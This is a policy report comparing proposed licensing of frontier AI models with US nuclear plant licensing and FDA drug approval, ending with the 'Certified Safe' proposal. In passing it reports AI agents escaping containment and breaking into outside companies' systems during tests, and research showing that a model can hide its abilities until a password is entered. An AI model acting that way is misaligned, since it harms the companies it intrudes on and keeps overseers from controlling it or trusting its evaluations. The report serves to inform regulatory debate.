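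By mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but the Commission's account mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic.

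By early December the Office had not publicly ordered an evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to use its stronger powers or is following a procedure that starts with questions.

### Too slow

Benifei thinks the Office has adequate powers over models on the market but too few people and too little political support to use them. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Not all of them supervise frontier models, because the Office also promotes AI research and industry. The FAA was short of engineers too, but it could leave most of the checking to Boeing's employees. The EU has no equivalent employees inside AI developers who act on the regulator's behalf.

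Getting access to models is another problem. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the US government had largely kept from users abroad. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can order a company to give it access, but the company may be under an American order not to.

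The Commission replies that it used its powers within a month of getting them and companies have already had to hand over information. It is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The facilities would help it check developers' claims, which it cannot do by letter alone.

The AI Office would face political difficulty even with more money and staff. Most frontier developers are American, President Trump opposes regulating them, and earlier EU investigations of technology companies angered the US government. The Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, so a decision to restrict an American model could become part of a much wider dispute. Benifei has called for the Office to have "operational independence".

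### Too burdensome

Companies have made the opposite complaint. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause much of the Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. Mistral still signed the Code. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but kept those for general-purpose models.

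The cost argument is fairly weak for frontier developers. Only about ten companies received the security questions, and most of them already publish safety frameworks and test their models before release. The Code mainly adds outside evaluation, reports to the Office and deadlines. Unlike a 30-day review, these requirements don't have to delay a launch if the developer does the work in time. The burden is heavier for a smaller company whose model passes 10²⁵ operations. Unless the Commission amends that threshold, it will become easier for smaller companies to reach as computing power gets cheaper.

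Virkkunen says competition is pushing companies to sell products they have not tested enough. She also said that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Under the Act, the company makes that decision first.

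## Nuclear plant licensing: a permit to build and a licence to operate

Unlike an AI developer in the EU, which can decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to sell, the owner of an American nuclear power station needs the government's approval twice, first for a permit to build the reactor and later for a licence to run it. Congress created this dual-gate system in 1954. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took it over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 and sets out the procedure in rules known as Part 50. Every commercial reactor now running in the United States was licensed under Part 50 except the two newest, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

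### What the NRC checks at each stage

An applicant for a construction permit submits a preliminary safety report. The NRC examines the site carefully at this stage but needs only a general description of the reactor, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). The agency must be satisfied that a plant of the proposed type can run at that location without undue risk to the public. Some technical questions can stay open if the applicant will answer them later. The permit lets the company build the plant but not load fuel.

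The company usually applies for the operating licence during construction. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Issuance of construction permits*, the NRC can't grant this licence until it has the complete final safety report and finds "reasonable assurance" that running the plant to its final design will not endanger the public.

NRC staff do most of the review, and a separate committee of experts advises on safety. The law requires a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects, but a hearing on an operating licence takes place only if someone asks for one. People who live near the plant can usually get a hearing if they raise a specific objection. A panel of administrative judges employed by the NRC hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, and then to a federal court.

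### Shoreham

In the late 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) expected to build a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, for less than $100 million. Residents fought the application through long hearings, but LILCO got its construction permit in 1973. It finished the plant in 1984, and the total cost eventually reached about $6 billion. The cost rose partly because LILCO enlarged the reactor, altered it to meet new safety rules and paid interest on a growing debt. New York's utility regulator also blamed about $1.4 billion of the cost on LILCO's mismanagement.

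The Three Mile Island accident happened while Shoreham was under construction. In 1980 the NRC began requiring a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of a plant before it would grant an operating licence. This was a serious problem on Long Island, where people east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to reach the mainland by road.

In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be safely evacuated and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO proposed that its own employees direct the traffic, but a state judge ruled in 1985 that the company had no legal power to do this.

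The NRC let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5% of full power from July 1985. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could accept a company's own emergency plan when local governments would not cooperate. The new rules assumed that officials would do their best in a real accident. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with Cuomo to close the plant and sell it to the state for $1, in return for higher electricity prices. Shoreham never operated commercially, and LILCO's customers spent decades paying most of its cost.

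The NRC granted Shoreham both a construction permit and an operating licence, but LILCO nearly went bankrupt paying interest on the idle plant while it waited for the licence. New York controlled the company's electricity prices, so it could offer LILCO a way out of its financial trouble.

Long Island's geography was the same in 1973. If the NRC had required an evacuation plan before it granted the construction permit, LILCO might have lost only a site and its planning costs.

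### The pressure to approve a finished plant

When Congress debated the 1954 law, industry witnesses complained that a company could build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Senator Hubert Humphrey feared instead that companies would get construction permits easily and spend heavily, and that the Atomic Energy Commission would then feel obliged to license their plants so that the money was not wasted. Congress kept the two steps despite both objections.

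In 1956 the Commission approved construction of an experimental reactor about 35 miles from Detroit, although its own safety advisers had not endorsed the project. The dispute went to court, where three trade unions argued that the Commission should have established that the reactor would be safe to operate before anyone built it.

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the unions and accepted that the Commission could postpone its final judgement, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. The Commission could not consider the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence. Even after that decision, the reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

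Justice William O. Douglas, a former SEC chairman, dissented. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Barring the agency from considering the investment doesn't solve the second problem, because refusing the licence would still make its earlier approval look like a mistake.

The Detroit reactor got its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the unions had good reason to worry about the reactor, though it doesn't prove that the Commission had given in to pressure.

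The NRC has sometimes acted against plants that were almost finished. In November 1982 it stopped most of the work at Zimmer, in Ohio, because of poor quality control, and the owners later converted the plant to burn coal. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the first time, to Byron, in Illinois, because it did not trust the checks on the contractors' work. The board approved Byron that October, after further inspections and hearings.

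Shoreham is better evidence for Douglas's view, because the NRC relaxed its emergency-planning rule after LILCO had finished the plant. The change also helped Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant, because neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in its emergency planning. The NRC licensed Seabrook in 1990, and the plant still operates. However, the NRC defended the new rule on the reasonable ground that a local government should not be able to veto a federal licence simply by refusing to plan.

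The number of licences the NRC has granted doesn't show how strong the pressure is. Companies abandoned many of the worst projects before the final decision, and nobody knows whether the NRC would have approved the other plants if they had not already been built.

### Rules that changed during construction

Part 50 lets a company start building before it has finished the design. If the NRC then changes a rule or rejects part of the final design, workers may have to tear out what they have already built. Nuclear companies have long blamed this for the high cost of American plants.

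*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants and found that the cost of a new plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs it analysed separately, although companies expect to get better at building a design with practice. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

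They then broke down the rise in cost of one common Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant. The government database they used attributed the rise to a growing number of safety rules, but also to rework, changing designs, starting construction with too little engineering done, and low morale. It did not measure how much each contributed.

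Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how safety rules affected the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. That cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting or slowing work on site.

The 30% does not include every effect of safety rules. A later design used a much thicker steel shell, partly so that the reactor could cool itself without an operator's help, and the researchers counted this as research and development. They also used their own judgement to divide the fall in workers' productivity among several causes. The containment building's direct costs were 3–4% of the cost of a whole plant, so the 30% may not apply to the rest.

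Bad management was another cause. One set of interviews found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little space, or got in the way of other crews. Earlier researchers had blamed larger reactors, a lack of standard designs and the number of companies that owned plants. Costs were already rising before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed it can't be the whole explanation. But productivity fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, which suggests the response to the accident made things worse.

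These studies mostly use "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night. They therefore understate the cost of delay. Interest was a large part of Shoreham's cost. Changing rules were probably a major cause of the cost increases, but the research does not show that they were the main one.

### One licence instead of two

The NRC asked Congress to let it merge the two approvals. It then put as much of its plan as it could into its own rule, *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989), known as Part 52. Congress wrote the combined licence into law in 1992.

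Under Part 52, a company can apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant. The NRC reviews the detailed design and holds the hearing before construction. It can also approve a site and its emergency planning years in advance, which would have helped LILCO. It can certify a reactor design once, and the designer can then sell it to many customers.

The NRC still checks the plant after construction, but against a list in the licence. The list sets out inspections, tests and analyses, and the result each must produce. For example, a pump might have to deliver a certain amount of water. The company has to show that it has met every item before it can load fuel. According to an NRC paper on the final rule, opponents can get another hearing only if they present evidence that the plant has failed to meet one or more of the criteria. They can't use that hearing to argue that the criteria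 were too weak.

This protects the company from a second dispute over the whole design but also makes the design harder to change. According to the same paper, a company would need an exemption to depart from a certified design, even to improve safety. The NRC can still order changes if it later discovers a serious danger.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for certification, according to Reuters Events' *U.S. developers find their own paths through regulatory maze*. During the process it found that each reactor could produce 77 megawatts instead of 50, and it then had to seek a new approval for the more powerful version.

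### Vogtle 3 and 4

Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first American reactors to operate under a combined licence. The NRC issued the licences in February 2012. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The project finished about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, including financing.

The National Academies attribute part of the delay to design changes that became necessary during construction. A combined licence slows such changes because the company may need the NRC to amend the licence first. But there were many other problems, including the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed the reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it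 in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

The checks after construction found faults. In 2021 NRC inspectors reported that some safety cables in Vogtle 3 were too close together, so a single fire or electrical fault might have disabled both a system and its backup. The company had to correct this before loading fuel. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that Vogtle 3 had met all its criteria, and the reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. Vogtle 4 followed in April 2024.

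Part 52 worked as intended in that nobody had to repeat the licensing hearing, but the plant was still expensive and late. Vogtle alone cannot show whether Part 50 would have been better or worse, because the design was untried and the industry had started almost no new reactors for decades.

### Faster reviews and a return to two steps

The NRC is now under pressure to decide quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and the following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A 2024 law had already set a 25-month deadline for some combined licences.

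In April 2026 a third set of rules, Part 53, came into force. It is optional and leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The older rules contain many requirements written for reactors cooled with ordinary water. Part 53 lets designers of other types analyse their own reactor's risks to work out what the reactor needs. NEI Magazine reported that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half. Companies can still choose between a combined licence and separate approvals.

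Several developers have gone back to separate approvals under Part 50, and the NRC granted three of them construction permits in 2026.

| Plant | Permit | NRC review | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | March 2026 | Technical review in under 18 months | Under way |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | September 2026 | 14 months | No start date |
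| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | November 2026 | 18-month schedule | Dow has not decided whether to build |

These reviews covered only the first step. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), the NRC expected in 2021 that a combined licence would take three to four years and the two separate approvals six to seven years in total. But a company can start building after the first approval, so some of the extra time overlaps with construction.

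The main attraction of Part 50 for a first plant is that the builder can fix problems before submitting the final design. The National Academies suggest using Part 50 for a demonstration plant and then having the improved design certified under Part 52 for later copies, which would avoid locking in the design before anyone has built it.

Dow also wants to limit its early spending. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that, after receiving the permit, Dow will develop suppliers and prepare its operating licence application. It wants the design, equipment and materials ready before it commits most of the money, and may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The Tennessee Valley Authority is still negotiating cost sharing with its partners, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR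 in the US* (2026). It already had an early site permit under Part 52, so it has combined parts of both licensing systems.

Other companies have had good reasons to prefer a single licence. NuScale planned to sell reactors to customers who would build and run them, and it chose Part 52 to reduce the customers' financial risk. Oklo, which planned to operate its own very small reactors, also applied for a combined licence. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because it lacked information. A company is more likely to lack such information when it has never built the design.

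TerraPower's experience suggests that early contact with the regulator can speed up a review. The company spent years talking to the NRC before filing a 14,000-page application, and held training sessions for the agency's staff, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process*. Such contact should help the NRC understand an unfamiliar reactor, but it means the staff learn about the design partly from the company that wants it approved.

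The harder decision will come when the plant is finished. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reported that the NRC's commissioners stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower expects to complete construction by February 2031 and must then satisfy the NRC that the reactor is safe as built. By then the company will have spent billions of dollars, some of it from the federal government, which is helping to pay for both this plant and Long Mott. The commissioners still may not take that money into account, but refusing a licence would mean telling the government that its own investment had failed.

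## Drug approval: permission to test and permission to sell

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government regulator, first to test a new medicine on people and then to sell it. The tests take place between these two gates, so the FDA knows far more about the drug at the second.

### One gate opens by default and the other stays shut

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company may begin the trial without a reply 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must also approve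 the trial, according to Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*.

To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA to approve a second application. The FDA has to conclude that the drug is safe for its intended use and that well-controlled studies provide "substantial evidence" that it works.

| | Permission to test | Permission to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Laboratory and animal tests | Human trials |
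| Usual time for the FDA to decide | 30 days | 6 to 12 months |
| If the FDA does nothing | The trial may start | The drug stays off the market |

These defaults matter most when the FDA is short of staff. If reviewers fall behind at the first gate, a trial they would have stopped may start. If they fall behind at the second, patients wait for a drug that might help them. The first outcome is easier to accept because early trials involve few people, who have agreed to take part, and the FDA can still order a hold after a trial has begun. Hassabis's proposed review of AI models would also take up to 30 days, but it would come just before release, the stage at which a drug faces the slower second gate.

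Lapteva and Pariser (2016) studied one year of applications to the FDA and found that the agency had put about 9% on hold. A hold takes effect immediately. One commenter on the FDA's rules suggested that companies should be able to exhaust their appeals before a hold takes effect, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The agency defended its procedure in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* by pointing out how little time its reviewers have before a study begins. But it must reply within 30 days when a company asks it to lift a hold, according to *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date*.

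### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Companies used to get permission to sell by default too. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to refuse, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

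In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide.

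Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. It did not need the FDA's permission to do that. *Certified Safe* reports that 17 American babies were born with defects because of thalidomide.

Congress changed both gates later that year. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. The FDA had 180 days to decide whether a drug could be sold, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had missed its deadline.

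### Who runs the trials

The company designs the trials for its application, usually after asking FDA staff what evidence they will want. Doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the patients, often with a contractor managing the trial, and the company pays for it.

Drug companies produce most of the evidence about their own products, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. But the FDA's own staff decide whether the evidence is good enough, whereas Boeing employees made many of those decisions for the FAA. FDA reviewers get data on individual patients and can redo the company's calculations, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals that run the trials. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) is therefore only partly right to give drug trials as a case where society doesn't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks.

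The design of the trials also makes cheating harder. In most large trials, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which. The company must specify in advance what it will measure, so it can't report only the flattering results afterwards.

### What the FDA learns between the gates

Trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage on perhaps 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

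Most drugs that enter clinical trials are not approved. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used trial records from 2000 to 2015 to track attempts to develop a particular drug for a particular disease. Of the attempts that entered Phase 1, 13.8% ended in approval. The approval rate ranged from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Of the attempts that reached Phase 3, 41% failed.

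Two earlier studies put the overall success rate at 9.6% and 10.4%. Wong and colleagues think theirs is higher partly because they filled in trials that were missing from the records. If a drug had Phase 1 and Phase 3 results, for example, they assumed it had also passed Phase 2. By all three estimates, a company that gets permission to test a drug will probably never sell it for that disease.

Companies abandon most of these drugs before the FDA has to refuse them. *Six decades of evidence* found that about 77% of the failures with a reported reason were due to biological problems, such as the drug not working or being toxic.

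Pfizer's torcetrapib shows that a large trial can reveal harm that smaller studies miss. The drug raised "good" cholesterol in smaller studies, so it looked likely to prevent heart attacks. Pfizer then tested it on about 15,000 people, but stopped the trial in December 2006 because 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. An agency that had to decide whether to allow sales after the early trials might easily have approved the drug.

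The main advantage of drug approval over two-step nuclear licensing is that companies learn how their product performs before the second decision. Drug companies spend a great deal between the gates, but they can stop after each phase, and what they learn bears directly on that decision. A nuclear company spends most of its money between the gates without finding out how the reactor behaves in operation.

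Trials still miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to 26%, and doctors might not connect a single case with the drug. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval and can add warnings or withdraw a drug.

### The cost of waiting

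Economists soon asked whether the 1962 law was worth the delay. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 per year before the law to about 16 per year after it. He used the earlier growth of the market to estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law, and attributed most of the fall to regulation. He also found little sign that new drugs had become more effective. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

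The fall was real, but Peltzman probably attributed too much of it to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Companies in both countries may have been running out of easy discoveries, but the steeper American fall still suggests that American rules had a large effect.

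Peltzman's claim about effectiveness has held up less well. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The ineffective products may not have made up 30% of what patients bought, since some may have sold poorly, but there was clearly room for improvement.

The dispute is hard to settle because the two kinds of mistake are not equally visible. Newspapers can name the victims of a dangerous drug that the FDA approved, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if it had approved a good drug sooner. This gives the agency a reason to be too cautious, whereas a theory of capture by industry would predict that it is too lenient.

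### Fees and deadlines since 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. It aimed to decide on 90% of "priority" drugs within six months and 90% of the rest within a year. Congress shortened the one-year target to ten months in 1997. For most new drugs, the ten months now start after a 60-day initial check. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

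The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug programme. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics of the law worried about this dependence. But a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have a worse conflict of interest, because an AI developer could replace a strict one. The industry's influence over the FDA comes more from the law's expiry every five years, because the agency negotiates new targets with drug companies before Congress renews it.

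The targets had a side effect. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), a study of new drugs approved since 1950, found that after 1992 many approvals came just before the deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later. According to *News Briefs*, the original estimate was a four- to five-fold higher rate of withdrawals or serious warnings than for drugs the FDA had approved earlier or after missing the deadline. The drugs with later problems included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

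Reviewers who were running out of time seem to have sometimes left questions unresolved. Difficult drugs do take longer to review, but if that explained the extra trouble with drugs approved near the deadline, those approved after it should have been at least as troublesome, and they were not.

The FDA disputed the study and pointed out errors in its data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published new figures, but maintained that the conclusion was right and that the FDA's own records also contained errors. In the revised data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a severe safety problem. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues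 found the same pattern, which makes a real effect more likely, though its size is uncertain.

Even if the effect is real, faster reviews could still have done more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the law was blamed for all the damage done by drugs that companies later withdrew. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues thought that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as quick without the added risk.

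### Approving drugs on less evidence

The FDA can also save time by asking for less evidence before approval. In 1992, partly in response to AIDS activists, it created accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug after showing an effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then confirm that patients benefit.

Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals often finish late. In 2022 government auditors found 104 such approvals with unfinished trials, and about a third of those had a trial behind schedule. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal. Once a product is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and a regulator that withdraws the product has to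 take it away from people who use it. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

In June 2025 the FDA began an experiment with even faster reviews, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one or two months if its drug served a national priority, such as affordability or American manufacturing. The lung cancer drug Hernexeos got accelerated approval for a new group of patients in six weeks, though its maker still has to do the confirmatory study. The evidence for approval included an early trial in which tumours responded in 76% of previously untreated patients, according to BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026).

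McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, some of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Some were fairly easy cases. The first was a version of an antibiotic that the agency had approved in 2002, and another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It is too early to know whether the newer drugs have hidden safety problems.

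The larger worry was favouritism. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reported that companies could not tell how the FDA chose the voucher winners. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that the agency's political leaders were making the approval decisions. Officially, the FDA's usual drug-review divisions still made the final decisions and applied the usual standards. The programme also drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands for lower prices.

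The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the voucher programme, which the health department denies. The agency also appears to have paused publishing the letters that tell companies why it rejected their drugs (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Without those letters, outsiders find it harder to check whether the agency treats companies equally.

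### Which conditions AI lacks

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned order on AI to the FDA's review of medicines. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), however, the leaked text provided only for 90 days of voluntary early access to models. Trump postponed even that version shortly before he was due to sign it.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who led the deadline study and has written a history of the FDA, has examined the analogy most carefully. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models badly, for four reasons.

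First, the product is hard to define, because a model can change after release, while a pill contains the same molecule after approval as it did in the trials. Second, nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a model. Third, a model can harm people who never used it, whereas most drugs mainly endanger the patients who take them. Fourth, several companies may share responsibility, because one may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service.

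*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) develops the second point. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly how much harm it does. A trial can then help to estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has a comparable description of an AI system helping to cause a catastrophe, so a model could pass every test because the examiners had not thought of the right one.

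Supporters of licensing can reply that medicine also started without these advantages. *Dark Speculation* notes that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count side effects. The FDA's demands helped, since the 1962 law made controlled trials a condition of selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* expects approval rules to give AI developers a similar reason to invent better safety tests. I find this argument convincing for dangers that examiners can already describe, such as help with hacking. It is weaker for unforeseen dangers, because even in 1937 doctors could recognise a poisoned patient. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, but suggest that governments learn from lighter forms of regulation while testing methods improve.

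The problem of products that change after approval may be more manageable. A drug company needs further permission to sell an approved drug for a new disease, and an AI regulator could likewise require a new review after substantial retraining. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours the FDA's system because it keeps the regulator in contact with the company at each stage. The paper also warns that normal government procedure may be too slow for AI.

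Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, rejects the analogy. He argues that models are closer to publications than to pills, and that American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Mark and Scher think the courts would probably allow a licensing scheme with proper safeguards, but no court has decided the question. Castro also expects approvals to become political. The voucher programme gives some support to that fear, even though the agency running it has published standards and decades of experience.

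His argument about speed depends on which gate AI regulators copy. A ten-month review would be about six times as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, so it would badly disrupt the industry. A rule like the one for drug trials would delay a developer by at most 30 days unless the regulator objected. But that rule is tolerable in medicine partly because the people at risk in early trials are volunteers. Hugging Face had not volunteered for OpenAI's hacking evaluation, so an AI regulator would need to check that a developer could contain its tests before letting them begin by default.

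## Proposals to license frontier models before training and before release

No country requires one licence to train a frontier model and another to release it. The most detailed plan for such a system is *Certified Safe*, which Cole Salvador published in 2024 and modelled mainly on how the FAA approves aircraft designs. In September 2026 OpenAI moved some way towards the idea by calling for compulsory safety documents during training and compulsory evaluations before release.

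### From a compute report to a deployment card

Salvador proposes a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Energy Department. A project would pass through five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next. The most important approvals are the authorisation to train the model and the certification to deploy it.

In the first phase, the developer informally discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computation it expects to use. Normally, only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations go beyond this phase, but the agency could also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

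The developer then applies for authorisation to train. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application, which has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and how the developer plans to deploy it
- a timetable showing how much computation each stage of training will use
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points during training
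- the safety measures that will apply during training
- the security of every data centre and office that will hold the model

In the most unusual part of the proposal, the developer forecasts a range of scores on standard tests for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and explains its reasoning. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for stricter security than the model needs, and one that is too low could lead the board to pause training.

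During training, the developer tests the checkpoints and the agency compares the results with the forecasts. The board could stop a run if, for example, a model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further. Meanwhile, the agency writes a "certification basis", the requirements this particular model must meet before release, and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets each one. The FAA does the same for aircraft, and added 32 special conditions to its usual list for the Airbus A380.

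In the fourth phase, the developer carries out the tests and the agency repeats a sample of them. Salvador suggests keeping the sample secret because companies have cheated on tests before. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have also shown that a developer can hide a model's abilities until the user enters a password. If the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that lists the model's permitted uses and the conditions attached to them.

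After release, the developer keeps testing the model and reports incidents. The agency inspects the company, and can fine it or withdraw the certification.

*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical problems with this plan and calls five "deep", meaning the system can't succeed without much more work on them. Two concern the release decision. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would establish that a model is safe, and many of the tests such a list would need don't exist. A third is that a company might secretly use an uncertified model internally. Salvador accepts that a government might start with the release gate alone and add the training gate once models become more attractive to thieves.

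### Other ways to divide the licences

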